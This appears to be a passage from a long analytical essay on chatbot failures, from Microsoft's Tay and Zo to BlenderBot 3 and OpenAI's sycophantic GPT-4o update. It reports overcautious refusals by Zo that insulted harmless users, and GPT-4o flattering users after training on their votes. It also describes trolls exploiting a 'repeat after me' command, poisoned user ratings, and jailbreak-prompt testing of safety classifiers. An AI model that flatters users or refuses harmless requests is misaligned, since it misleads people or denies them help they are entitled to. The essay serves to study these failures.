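Zoe Quinn, the game developer whom Tay had insulted, placed the failure even earlier, at the design stage. New America quotes Quinn as saying that engineers have failed if they don't ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" while designing a product. The team would hardly have needed a test to answer that question about "repeat after me", since the command let any stranger publish any sentence under Microsoft's name.

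Russell Thomas blamed poor quality control. He guessed that the command was left over from development, in which case someone should have reviewed Tay's commands before release and deleted the ones the public had no use for. That check is routine and doesn't require anticipating trolls. But his diagnosis depends on where the command came from, and Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* notes that the public does not know whether it was even a built-in feature. If someone wrote it as a game for users, which seems more likely, a check for leftovers would not have removed it.

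The blog Smerity blamed the data that Microsoft had loaded into Tay before the launch. It argued that this data was already offensive, that many of the worst tweets reused old material, and that Tay may not have learned anything from users while it was online. If so, a tester might have found the problem without any tricks, by asking Tay about Hitler or feminism a few dozen times. BuzzFeed News reports that during the closed trial before the launch, somebody asked Tay whether it would kill baby Hitler, and it replied, "of course". That reply is reassuring only if Tay would not have answered most questions the same way.

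CNN (2016) contrasted Microsoft's filtering of its source data with what Tay said later. The filter did not seem to cover what users supplied. A list of forbidden words would have solved only part of this problem. In Popular Science's *Here’s How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot*, AI researcher Mark Riedl said that the problem "goes way beyond having a dictionary of bad words". When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up", which contains no bad words.

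Several of these diagnoses could be true at once, but outsiders can't check them all equally well. They would need Microsoft's test records to know whether it did too little hostile testing, and Tay's code to know whether it overlooked a leftover command. The design fault, however, is visible in the published conversations. Tay had a command that republished strangers' words, with no working check on their content. Sinders and Quinn's diagnosis is therefore the best supported, regardless of how Microsoft tested Tay.

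### The earlier cases

In 2015, Coca-Cola ran an automated Twitter campaign that turned gloomy messages into cheerful pictures made of letters and symbols. The website Gawker fed it lines from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, and the company's account tweeted them. Ingram recalled the episode the day after Tay's launch, and so did Ftrain, which treats online trolling of companies as routine.

Coca-Cola's campaign is the best precedent for Tay because the fault was nearly identical. Both companies let strangers choose words for a corporate account to post, and neither failure required the software to learn anything. Coca-Cola, one of the best-known brands in the world, had its failure on the same website only a year earlier.

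IBM's Watson is a weaker precedent. Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, cited by Wikipedia, compared Tay to this question-answering program, which began to swear after IBM's own researchers gave it data from Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang. Nobody was attacking Watson. The case is a good warning about source data, so it supports Smerity's argument more than the view that Microsoft forgot about trolls.

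Azeem Azhar, the expert whom Business Insider consulted, pointed to online polls. The public was then voting to name a British research ship Boaty McBoatface, and in the 1990s internet users had voted Hank the Angry Drunken Dwarf to the top of a magazine's beauty poll. Azhar said people had behaved this way online for nearly two decades and that any product manager knows about it.

Darius Kazemi, a well-known hobbyist bot maker, said that most of his bots don't interact with people directly, and that he makes them seem "as inhuman and alien as possible". Rosenberg (2016), in *What does it mean to build bots ethically?*, quotes him explaining that a simple, machine-like bot hurts people less if it says something awful. Microsoft, by contrast, gave Tay a teenager's personality and had it answer everybody.

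*Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) makes the most ambitious case that Tay's failure was foreseeable. The three computer ethicists had already written in 2008 that a developer's ignorance of what a program will eventually do is no excuse and is itself an ethical lapse. In 2011 they had asked for programs that are "boringly predictable".

They distinguish ordinary software from what they call learning software, which changes its own program in response to its interactions. Ordinary software stays the same after release, so somebody understands the code well enough to trace an error to its cause. Learning software keeps changing, and often nobody understands it that well. Its developers therefore can't be confident about how it will behave and should expect surprises. They argue that developers must therefore limit the damage before release, and that shutting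 Tay down once it had become abusive was too late.

If developers must always expect the unexpected, as this argument holds, then every failure of learning software is foreseeable by definition, and "foreseeable" no longer separates a careless company from an unlucky one. The argument also assumes that Tay's learning caused the abuse, which no outsider has documented. "Repeat after me" was completely predictable, which is why it was so useful to the people on /pol/.

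Miller and colleagues are more convincing about supervision. They consider human monitoring during the first 24 hours a minimum, and claim that it would have kept all the offensive tweets from the public. The attackers would not have known whether their tricks worked. For this, someone would have to read each tweet before it went out. At Tay's average of 100 tweets a minute and five seconds per tweet, that would take eight or nine people reading without a break, and more at busy times. A company of Microsoft's size could have hired them, or slowed the bot down until a smaller team could keep up.

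The paper also asks whether Microsoft acted because of the tweets or because of the outcry. BuzzFeed News found several of the tweets still online at 10 a.m. Pacific time on Thursday, at least ten hours after Tay signed off. This doesn't settle the question, but it gives little sign that the team was watching closely and had a plan for cleaning up.

Miller and colleagues are also right to judge Tay as an experiment, since Microsoft called it one. Cheng told Fast Company that her projects had all tended to be "social, interactive, high risk, and ambiguous". University researchers who want to run a risky experiment on people need volunteers, controlled conditions and a review board's approval, and Miller and colleagues think a board would probably have objected to Tay. They want similar boards for all learning software that deals with the public. Such a review would be a heavy burden for a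 bot that tells jokes, but a board member would probably have asked Quinn's question.

### Why XiaoIce was a poor guide

Microsoft had some reason to be confident. XiaoIce had talked to tens of millions of people without a comparable scandal, and Lee cited its success in his apology. Motherboard took this as his explanation of how Microsoft had overlooked Twitter's reputation for abuse.

Censorship of the Chinese web may have helped keep XiaoIce polite. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* observes that Microsoft expected the same warm reception for Tay but chose a public medium. Neither difference alone explains why Tay failed and XiaoIce didn't. XiaoIce was also on Weibo, where posts are public, and The Verge's *Why Microsoft is betting its future on AI* describes it as one of the most popular celebrity accounts there. Microsoft also ran a sister bot, Rinna, in Japan, which has no comparable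 censorship, and Nadella said the Japanese bot had also worked.

More fundamentally, Microsoft's figures for XiaoIce measured the wrong thing. The number of users and the length of their conversations show how much people enjoyed the bot overall, and most of those people wanted a pleasant chat. An attacker looks for the one message that gets the worst answer, and ten billion friendly conversations may not include it. Microsoft would have learned more about the risks on Twitter by paying a few people to try to make XiaoIce say something unforgivable. It published no results from any such test.

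The user studies Lee described may have had the same weakness. "Diverse user groups" presumably means people of different ages and backgrounds. Even diverse volunteers tend to cooperate with a company's study, and Lee didn't say that any of them were there to cause trouble.

At Build, Nadella said that Microsoft would keep developing its Chinese and Japanese bots and try to learn why they "work differently". Microsoft had needed to know this a week earlier, before it took XiaoIce's record as a reason to expect Tay to succeed on Twitter.

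### Microsoft's case for public trials

In Microsoft's defence, Lee wrote that the company could not fully predict how people might misuse a system without learning from mistakes, and that developing AI properly means trying it with many people, often in public.

Simple arithmetic supports him up to a point. If each person has a probability *p* of stumbling on a fault, and *n* people try the bot independently, then

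$$P(\text{someone finds it})=1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one person in 10,000 would think of saying "repeat after me" to a chatbot. A study with 200 volunteers would have only a 2 percent chance of finding the fault, while 50,000 users would be almost certain to find it. No company can recruit 50,000 people for a private study, so on these numbers the public will find faults that the study missed.

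Hostile testers are more likely to find the fault because they are looking for it. If each had a one in ten chance of trying the command, a group of 20 would have an 88 percent chance of finding it. But one in ten may be too high, since the users of /pol/ were very hostile and still missed the command for almost six hours. This is the best evidence for Lee's side, and it casts doubt on the idea that an afternoon with a few hostile testers would have prevented Tay's failure.

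But the people on /pol/ were guessing from outside, while Microsoft's staff could look up the command if, as seems likely, someone had written it as a rule. A tester working through a list of Tay's rules would eventually have reached "repeat after me", typed an offensive sentence and seen Tay repeat it. Lee was right that nobody can predict every misuse, but this command was in Microsoft's own software, and Coca-Cola's experience had already shown what people would do with it.

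A company that needs the public to help test a bot can still start with a small group. In VentureBeat's *How Microsoft plans to find you the best bots*, from the autumn of 2016, Cheng said Microsoft was doing other experiments but wanted to test them "in a more private way" first. She said new bots aren't very good at first, and a company might do better to release them gradually, make its mistakes and build up a following. Microsoft could have done this with Tay, which was already running on Kik and GroupMe. On those services, a sentence dictated to the bot would have gone back only to the person or group that had asked for it.

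## Blocked topics in Zo and Yandex's Alice

Microsoft released Zo, Tay's more cautious successor, on only one messaging app, Kik, for reasons Fortune (2016) found unclear. Zo also avoided certain subjects, according to BloombergQuint's headline, *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*. Blocking dangerous subjects was one of the first fixes people suggested after Tay failed, but Tay already had a few blocks, which did not prevent its failure.

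### How a blocklist works

The simplest blocklist is a file of words and parts of words. Before a bot posts anything, the software searches the text for every entry and discards the text if it finds one. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) describes a free list called wordfilter, which hobbyist bot maker Darius Kazemi wrote for Twitter bots. It matches parts of words, so an entry for a slur also catches its plural and most compounds containing it.

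A chatbot can run the same search on what users type. If it finds a match, it can reply with a prepared line, such as a request to change the subject. It can also count the matches and end the conversation with a user who persists. Blocking a whole topic takes more work, because the developers have to list the names, places and customs that people mention when they talk about it.

A word list's effectiveness depends on whether the software checks the user's message, the bot's reply or both. When Tay denied the Holocaust with "It was made up", only the user's question contained a word that a list could have caught. Abuse that users dictated to Tay appeared in both their messages and its posts, so checking either would have caught it if the words had been on the list.

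### Tay's own blocks

Tay's prepared answers about Eric Garner are the clearest sign that Microsoft had blocked something before the launch. When asked about the Gamergate harassment campaign on 23 March, however, Tay told one user "i think i do", apparently meaning that it supported the campaign. It then began sending one of a few nearly identical answers, such as "Gamer Gate sux. All genders are equal and should be treated fairly." The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) took this as a sign that Tay's staff had stepped in during the day. That would explain why Sinders had found no such reply.

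If the Post is right, Microsoft could add a block within hours, while the bot was running. It added one for a harassment campaign but apparently not for Hitler, whose name still appeared in Tay's posts that night.

Neither block affected the "repeat after me" command. Russell Thomas, on his blog Exploring Possibility Space, counted the Gamergate answer as part of what Peter Lee called "a lot of filtering". He thought that answer and the repeat command were both rules. If he was right, neither rule checked the other's output. The Garner rule chose an answer when somebody brought up Garner, and would not have checked a sentence about the Holocaust that another rule was about to post.

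Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the blocks overrode the command when a user dictated a sentence about Garner or Gamergate. Even if they did, they covered only a few subjects, and users could dictate a sentence about anything.

A week after Tay's launch, MIT Technology Review (2016) named several "obvious fixes", including a list of terms to avoid. The article objected that none of them addressed the root problem, which was that Tay had no idea what it was saying. This is true, but software can block a slur without understanding it. The objection is stronger for abuse made of ordinary words, and it turned out to apply to Zo.

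### Zo's remark about the Qur'an

Microsoft programmed Zo to avoid politics and religion. In July 2017, BuzzFeed News reported that Zo had volunteered an opinion on both.

When the reporter typed only "Sarah palin", the name of a former candidate for vice president, Zo answered that "people can say some awful things when talking politics so i don't discuss". The reporter then asked, "What do you think about healthcare?" Zo's reply, only its fourth message in the conversation, was "The far majority practise it peacefully but the quaran is very violent", according to Neowin's transcript.

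Microsoft never published Zo's list, but a made-up one with three entries, "palin", "muslim" and "quran", reproduces both kinds of mistake. A user who writes "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim" matches the second entry and gets a prepared refusal, although the message is harmless and the user may need a kind answer. The healthcare question matches nothing, so the software passes it to the bot, which replies with its line about the Qur'an. Checking the reply against the same list would also miss this line, because the bot misspells the word as "quaran". A programmer can add the misspelling to the list, but that only prevents a repeat of the same error.

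The reply reads as if it came from a different conversation, since "practise it" refers to a religion that nobody had mentioned. Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Zo's personality came from publicly available conversations and some private chats, so the line may have been a stored remark matched to the wrong question. It could also have been a new sentence, since Microsoft later said that Zo used neural networks to generate conversation.

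Zo's other lapse was milder. When the reporter sent only Osama bin Laden's name, Zo replied that his capture had followed years of intelligence gathering under more than one administration. This broke Microsoft's rule against politics, but few people would find it offensive. The reply mainly shows how incomplete the list of blocked topics was, since bin Laden's name is an obvious entry for a bot meant to avoid politics.

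Microsoft said it had taken action against such replies and that they were rare, but it gave no rate. If one reply in 10,000 were this bad, a reporter would have about a 1 in 2,500 chance of seeing one in the first four messages. Either such replies were more common than that, or the reporter had held many conversations and published the worst. Microsoft also said controversial answers were a problem because they wouldn't encourage people to keep talking to the bot. By that standard, Zo's frequent refusals were a problem too.

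### What Zo refused to hear

A Quartz writer chatted with Zo on and off for more than a year. Her July 2018 article, *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, compares messages that differ by only a few words. When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes," Zo gave a sympathetic reply and asked what had happened. When she added "for being Muslim," Zo gave one of several prepared refusals, which included a complaint about people who keep talking politics. Zo responded warmly to a mention of church on Sunday but dismissed her when she said a song had played at her bar mitzvah. For much of that year, Zo also reacted badly to the names Iraq and Iran, even in a greeting.

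If a user kept returning to a blocked subject, Zo ended the conversation with "like im better than u bye". A pause or an apology would have cut off trolls just as well, without insulting users whose harmless messages had triggered the blocklist.

These are one writer's conversations, and she doesn't say how often each result came up. But changing only one phrase is a good way to find what triggers a refusal, and the bar mitzvah reply is hard to explain as a general ban on religion. She suggests that nearly all the blocked subjects matched those that trolls had used against Tay. This seems likely, because a team that builds its list from an attack will list the groups the attackers insulted. Members of those groups also use the same words about themselves.

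Her headline goes too far, because Tay called for genocide in public, while Zo was rude to people in private chats. Her essay also says Zo had learned to regard certain religions as subversive, which overstates what a list of words can do. Users can't see the list, however, and a Muslim teenager who is told that the bot has no interest in religion may well take it personally.

Shortly after Quartz asked Microsoft for comment, Zo's replies to a few terms became somewhat milder. When somebody wrote "Jews" or "Arabs", it tried to change the subject, though it still eventually left the conversation. Microsoft said it used "checks and balances" to protect Zo from exploitation and was refining its boundaries, but declined to explain the bar mitzvah reply. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Zo stayed active on social networks until 2019.

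### Counting the wrong refusals

How often a blocklist is wrong depends on who is talking to the bot. Suppose, with invented figures, that a list catches 90 percent of abusive messages and wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless ones. If *s* is the share of all messages that are abusive, then

$$\text{share of blocked messages that are abusive}=\frac{0.9\,s}{0.9\,s+0.01\,(1-s)}$$

During an attack in which half of the messages are abusive, 99 percent of the messages the list blocks are abusive. On an ordinary day, when one message in a thousand is abusive, the same list blocks about eleven harmless messages for every abusive one.

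Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that it had seen no coordinated attempts to corrupt Zo. The company had given ordinary teenagers a bot with defences against the people who attacked Tay. Microsoft cited more than 100 million conversations, so if even 1% of them had included a wrongful refusal, more than a million conversations would have been affected.

Kazemi's list includes a slur against people of Pakistani descent that is also the first four letters of "Pakistan". He said he was willing to lose a few words like "Pakistan" to avoid letting abuse through. Schlesinger and colleagues, one of whom worked at Microsoft Research, answer that Pakistan is a country as well as a word, and that a bot that can't mention it makes its people and their descendants abroad invisible.

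Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different kinds of bots. Kazemi wrote his list for programs that generate their own tweets. If the list blocks one, the program makes another and nobody notices. When the same list screens what users type, each mistake affects a person who has just said where their family comes from. The argument from invisibility is therefore much stronger against Zo than against a bot that posts random jokes.

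Schlesinger and colleagues also argue that deleting particular words can't remove racism, because racism isn't located in those words. *Let's Talk About Race* reproduces their example, a chat they had with Zo in September 2017. They recommended A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music, and asked Zo to look it up. Zo still remembered the subject a few turns later, which was impressive at the time. When they asked what it thought, it replied "Choctaw", the name of an Indigenous people from the southeastern United States. The researchers suspect that the software had linked the band to Indigenous peoples in general and produced the first name it had. They found the answer disrespectful because it treated thousands of nations as interchangeable. Adding "Choctaw" to a blocklist would not be a sensible fix, because it would shut out the Choctaw.

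They propose giving bots more conversations about race to learn from, including history, music and talks with children about growing up as a person of colour. They report that Zo recognised many white electronic musicians but had trouble with the names of Black hip-hop artists, so the problem was partly a lack of data. More good examples on a subject would also make it harder for attackers to control what the bot says about it. If the subject is simply blocked, the bot has no suitable reply when a message gets past the blocklist. But collecting such conversations is slow and expensive, and a company would still need a filter to stop users from making the bot repeat slurs.

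### Alice and the enemies of the people

In October 2017, the Russian technology company Yandex launched a voice assistant called Alice, which is unrelated to Richard Wallace's program of the same name. Misha Bilenko, who ran Yandex's machine intelligence research, had spent a decade at Microsoft. At the launch, an interviewer asked him how he would keep Alice from becoming another racist troll.

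Bilenko answered, in Chatbots Magazine's *The Yandex Chatbot* (2017), that the team had spent a lot of time managing Alice's content, which was hard "given all the poor language on the internet". He said the team had used machine learning to create blacklists of terms and phrases, which had "successfully shut out unacceptable responses". The software tried to filter replies before users heard them. Users could flag any bad reply that got through, and the system would learn from the flags to avoid similar ones. He added that problems would still come up and the work would have to continue.

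The blocked topics came up within two weeks. The AI Incident Database's *Russian Chatbot Supports Stalin and Violence* collects press reports that Alice had appeared to endorse the Stalinist terror of the 1930s. One headline quotes Alice as saying it was necessary to shoot enemies of the people. The database classes the case as a failure of specification, meaning that the system did not do what its makers really wanted, but classes Tay as a failure of robustness. The distinction is reasonable if users merely asked Alice for its views, but the headlines don't establish how hard users had to push for such answers.

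"Shoot", "enemies" and "people" are ordinary words. Yandex could have blocked the phrase "enemies of the people", which Stalin's government used for its victims, but Alice would then have refused to help a pupil with homework about the purges. Blocking Stalin's name would have been even worse for a Russian assistant. The reply was unacceptable because it approved of the shootings, and a list of blocked terms can't separate replies that approve of them from replies that describe them.

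Bilenko returned to the subject in 2018, after Alice's own trouble, at a conference in San Francisco. According to MIT Technology Review, he said Tay's bugs had taught great lessons and called the episode "a really useful case study". He stressed the importance of fixing problems quickly, which he said is not easy. Alice's flagging system follows this sensible lesson, but a flag arrives only after somebody has heard the reply, and by then they may have taken a screenshot.

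### Trained filters

In 2018 Quartz also described a different kind of filter. Automat, which built chatbots for businesses, used what it called troll models to distinguish angry customers with genuine requests from people swearing at the bot for fun. Both groups might use the same words, so the program had to classify the message as a whole.

Most large AI companies now use filters of this kind, called classifiers. Developers train a classifier on many texts that people or other programs have labelled as acceptable or not, and it estimates how likely a new text is to be unacceptable. It can in principle give different scores to "We're all Jews here" and "They're all Jews here", which Quartz used as an example of sentences that a word list can't tell apart. The developer chooses the score at which the system intervenes. With a lower threshold, the system lets less abuse through but refuses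 more harmless messages, so the trade-off that Kazemi described remains, though a good classifier makes it much less severe.

Companies often put one classifier on the user's message and another on the model's reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of such a pair at Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude. The researchers used a program to write 10,000 prompts designed to get the model to help with dangerous subjects such as chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. On ordinary traffic, they raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points.

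Those figures don't carry over directly to a bot like Zo. Few teenagers mention nerve gas in everyday chat, but many mention their religion, so a filter for hateful speech has many more chances to wrongly refuse someone. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05 percent on ordinary traffic for a later version of the classifiers. That version reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it, as a filter would have needed to do to catch "It was made up".

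## Chatbots that learned from their users after Tay

People most often conclude from Tay that a company shouldn't let the public train a live bot. Nobody outside Microsoft has shown that Tay learned from its attackers, but the advice makes sense because live learning lets a few people change what a bot says to everyone. Companies have followed it only in part. Meta put a chatbot online in 2022 partly to collect conversations for training, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' votes.

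### Four routes from a user to a model

Users can influence a chatbot most quickly within the current conversation, where their words affect its next answer to them but not its answers to anyone else. If the bot posts in public, strangers can still read those answers, as they did when Tay repeated lines that people dictated to it.

BlenderBot 3, the chatbot Meta released in August 2022, kept long-term written notes about each person it talked to. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) give the example of a user who writes, "Yes, it's all true, my cat is black!" The software condenses this to a note about owning a black cat. Later, it checks whether a note would help with the next reply and, if so, adds one to the text the model reads, without changing the model's weights. A note can affect the same user's conversation within seconds, but it would affect other users only if the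 developer pooled everyone's notes or a fault mixed them up.

Training a later version of a chatbot on saved conversations can affect what all users see, but it usually takes months, so staff have time to remove the worst material.

The fourth route is ratings. Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply, and the company can train the next version to produce more of what people liked. This also affects everybody once the company releases the update. Users have less control when they rate replies than when they write messages, because they can only approve or reject what the model wrote.

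A chatbot that searches the web or social media also takes in text by people who may never have used it. BlenderBot 3 searched the web, and Grok searches posts on X.

### BlenderBot 3 and its asterisk

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022, on a dedicated website. The bot used a language model with 175 billion weights. Meta wanted the public to test it because paid testers talk about what researchers ask them to. Meta AI (2022) argued at the launch that researchers can't predict or simulate every conversation in a laboratory. Visitors could rate each reply, give a reason for disliking it, and untick a box if they didn't want Meta to record the chat for research.

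The title of the technical report calls BlenderBot 3 an agent that "continually* learns". In the asterisk's footnote, Shuster and colleagues explain that they will train in large batches and that "the model is not updated online", meaning that it does not learn during conversations. The report cites Tay as an example of what hostile users can do.

Meta also screened both the user's message and the bot's reply with a trained classifier and a list of keywords. If either looked unsafe, the bot changed the subject. These checks protected the person chatting but did not address the risk that abusive chats and dishonest ratings would end up in the next round of training. Meta's researchers developed a different method for that.

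### Telling helpers from trolls

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that trolls tend to be repeat offenders. Ten odd ratings from the same person are better evidence of bad faith than a single odd rating, which may be a mistake, so a filter should look at the person as well as the message.

Their task was to train a classifier that separates safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels that users had supplied and that might be false. They first divided the labelled messages into several parts. For each part, they trained a model on the others and had it predict the labels it had not seen. If a user's label is *y* (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and the model's estimated probability of "unsafe" is *p*, the trust score of that example is

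$$f=y\,p+(1-y)(1-p)$$

This is simply the probability that the model gives to the label the user chose. One of their methods then mixes the score of the example with the average score of everything else from the same user:

$$\text{score}=\alpha f+(1-\alpha)\,\bar f_{\text{other}}$$

The software discards examples whose final score is too low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people each mark an insult as safe and the model is 90 percent sure it is unsafe. Both examples get a trust score of 0.1. If the first person's other labels average 0.9 and the second's average 0.3, then with *α* at one half the final scores are 0.5 and 0.2. With a cutoff of 0.4, the software keeps the first person's label, which may be an honest disagreement, and drops the second's.

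The main test used real messages and simulated trolls. Paid workers had written 30,000 messages for an earlier project, making half of them deliberately hard to classify. About a tenth of the messages were unsafe. For each run, Ju and colleagues drew a training set of 200 messages and divided it among simulated users, with about ten messages each. Half of these users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80 percent of the time.

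With only honest users, the classifier's error rate on the test messages was 4 percent, with the safe and unsafe classes weighted equally. Including the trolls without a filter raised it to 31 percent. The best filter, which removed users who disagreed with the model too often and then removed suspicious labels from the remaining users, cut it to 12 percent. A perfect filter, given the trolls' identities, reached 8 percent. Filters that used only individual messages got no lower than 19 percent.

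The gain was large, but the filtering also discarded a lot of good data. The best filter found 83 percent of the troll examples, but 46 percent of what it removed came from other users. A company with millions of ratings can spare that data. The loss is more serious if those users are mostly people whose honest views are unusual. Ju and colleagues did not examine whether they were.

No filter worked against what Ju and colleagues call the "gaslight troll", a user who sends only disguised abuse and always labels it safe. The error rate was 21 percent without a filter, the same with one filtering method, and between 28 and 38 percent with the others. The model judging the users had learned from the same data, in which nobody had labelled that sort of abuse correctly, so its judgments tended to match the trolls' labels. These are also the trolls most like the people who attacked Tay, who wanted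 the bot to treat abuse as normal talk.

The researchers then tried the idea on 81 real BlenderBot 3 conversations, containing 527 messages from users. Considering each user's messages together again worked better than considering each message alone. The data had no labels for users, so the test only measured how well the method spotted bad messages, and it was too small to prove much. The method also needs a history for each user, so it would have very little information about thousands of strangers who read the same instructions on a message board and send two messages each.

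### What the public bot said

BlenderBot 3 was in the news within three days of its release. It told a Wall Street Journal reporter that Donald Trump was still president and "always will be", according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022). It also said it was "not implausible" that Jewish people controlled the economy. *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive* describes how Thorbecke got the chatbot to claim that there was a lot of evidence of a stolen election, that it was human, and that it had an Asian wife.

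Some journalists assumed that Meta's chatbot had learned this from the public. Popular Science's *Meta’s new chatbot is already parroting users’ prejudice and misinformation* made the claim in its headline, and Bloomberg described chatbots in general as software that learns from its interactions with the public. But Meta had not retrained the model since the launch, so one visitor's messages could not have affected its replies to another through its weights. Silicon UK's *Meta Gathers AI Data As Chatbot Calls Zuckerberg ‘Creepy’* reported this correctly at the time and contrasted the chatbot with Tay.

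Meta's chatbot also gave some bad replies without being provoked. The Media Leader's *Meta's new AI chatbot spouts offensive speech* reproduces a post by the reporter Jeff Horwitz, who wrote that his examples came from "a fresh browser and a brand new conversation". If so, earlier turns and stored notes can't explain those replies, which leaves the material Meta had trained the model on and the pages it found by searching.

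AI researcher Gary Marcus guessed in Thorbecke's article that the bot had learned from Reddit and Wikipedia, and that it called Trump president because he appeared in most of the older data. The training data did include Reddit discussions, according to the technical report. Shuster and colleagues also found that the bot tended to copy search results directly, even when they were wrong or outdated. Its opinions were as inconsistent as Tay's. In other conversations with Bloomberg, it approved of Joe Biden or supported Bernie Sanders.

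Meta was partly to blame for the confusion, because its launch post said that the more people interact with the model, "the more it learns from its experiences". Microsoft had made nearly the same promise about Tay. The correction was in a footnote to a technical report, where few reporters would look on the first weekend.

### Meta's defence

Meta kept BlenderBot 3 online and defended it, whereas Microsoft had taken Tay down after 16 hours. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, wrote on 8 August that it was "painful to see some of these offensive responses" but that public demonstrations were important for building robust systems. By then Meta had collected 70,000 conversations, and users had flagged as inappropriate 0.11 percent of the 260,000 bot messages covered by their feedback.

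That is about 290 messages, which is almost certainly too low. The follow-up study, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), reports that the public flagged only 0.1 percent of the bot's messages as inappropriate from August to November. When Meta later paid people to judge a sample from the same period, they found 1.1 percent inappropriate. Most people who get a nasty reply evidently don't report it. At the higher rate, about 30,000 of the bot's 2.8 million messages in that period would have been inappropriate.

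Meta also pointed out that users had to be adults, accept that the bot might say untrue or offensive things, and agree not to provoke it deliberately. This gave users fair warning, but their promise did little to restrain them, since Xu and colleagues classed about 30 percent of them as adversarial or toxic. They used a rough threshold, counting a conversation if Meta's safety classifier had flagged more than 5 percent of its messages. In these conversations, 2.4 percent of the bot's replies were inappropriate, about four times the rate in the others.

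In *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, Meyer (2022) thought Meta's defence was "actually fair enough", since a company should find such faults before it builds a product on the technology. Peter Lee made the same argument for Tay, but it was stronger in Meta's case because visitors to BlenderBot's website had chosen to try an experiment and had read a warning, whereas Tay's posts appeared on Twitter to people who had done neither. Meta also used the conversations as it had said it would, and published the results.

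### What the conversations were worth

BlenderBot 3x, the follow-up model, came out in June 2023, ten months after BlenderBot 3 launched. Xu and colleagues used chats from up to mid-November 2022 in their experiments, so even the latest took about seven months to influence a published model.

The researchers tried the most literal form of learning from users, training the bot to write like them. They used a smaller version of BlenderBot and scored its replies with a reward model, a program that predicts whether people would call a reply good. The reward model classified 83 percent of the bot's replies as good before the extra training, and 79 percent after the bot was trained on everything the users had written. The drop is not surprising, since paid judges had rated a third of the users' messages as bad.

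Training on the bot's own replies worked much better, provided they had been labeled good or bad. When the researchers used the public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly, the score rose to 85 percent. When they had the reward model label every reply and trained the bot on those labels, it rose to 90 percent. The same reward model produced these scores, so the final comparison, by human judges, is more convincing. The judges rated 94.4 percent of BlenderBot 3x's replies as good, against 85.3 percent for the original.

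The troll filter helped much less with real users than in the simulation, where it had cut errors by more than half. A reward model that Xu and colleagues trained on about 94,000 raw ratings from the public agreed with careful human judges 80.7 percent of the time. Removing users who looked unreliable raised this to 82.0 percent. The gain seems to have been small partly because real trolls are less consistent than simulated ones. People who sent the bot abuse often still rated its answers honestly.

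Paying for good labels helped more than cleaning up free ones. The reward model reached 88.8 percent with about 23,000 judgments from paid workers, a quarter of the number of free labels, and 89.2 percent with the cleaned public ratings added. A company worried about trolls in its feedback can therefore get most of the benefit from a modest number of vetted paid workers. The public is still useful for supplying the conversations, because visitors typed many things that hired workers would not have thought of.

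A bot that people like better isn't necessarily safer. In conversations where users had been most abusive, the smaller bot gave safe replies 64 percent of the time before it learned from the ratings and 60 percent afterward. The researchers then taught it a single prepared refusal for unsafe conversations. It answered safely 99 percent of the time but used the refusal everywhere, much as Zo had, and its quality score fell from 90 percent to 40. When they varied the refusal to fit the subject and also trained the bot on harmless conversations in which refusing was the wrong answer, the quality score returned to 90 percent and the replies stayed safe.

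### How users' votes helped make GPT-4o a flatterer

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and all users had it by the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, behavior that OpenAI calls sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of what happened, and Microsoft never gave a similar one for Tay.

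OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning. The model answers many prompts, several scoring systems rate each answer, and the training program makes highly rated answers more likely. The scores measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For the April update, OpenAI added a score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

OpenAI initially thought that several changes, each of which had looked good alone, had together weakened the main score that limited flattery. These changes included the votes, newer data and changes to memory. OpenAI thought the votes had probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. It had also seen stored memory make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened generally.

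A simplified example shows how the balance can tip. Suppose the training program adds up two scores, *q* for quality and *u* for how much users will like the answer, and gives quality the weight *w*:

$$\text{reward}=w\,q+(1-w)\,u$$

In an invented example, a frank answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.95. If *w* is the weight on quality and the remaining weight goes to popularity, the frank answer wins by 0.84 to 0.59 when *w* is 0.8, but the flattering answer wins by 0.77 to 0.72 when *w* is 0.4. Once *w* falls below about 0.47, training pushes the model toward the flattering answer, even though neither answer has changed and nobody has voted dishonestly.

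The update did well on OpenAI's standard test questions and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some of the staff who try out each model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while. The company had no test for sycophancy among the checks a model must pass before launch.

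OpenAI trusted good test results over the unease of a few experts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it. The hand testers were the only people in the process looking for something other than user approval.

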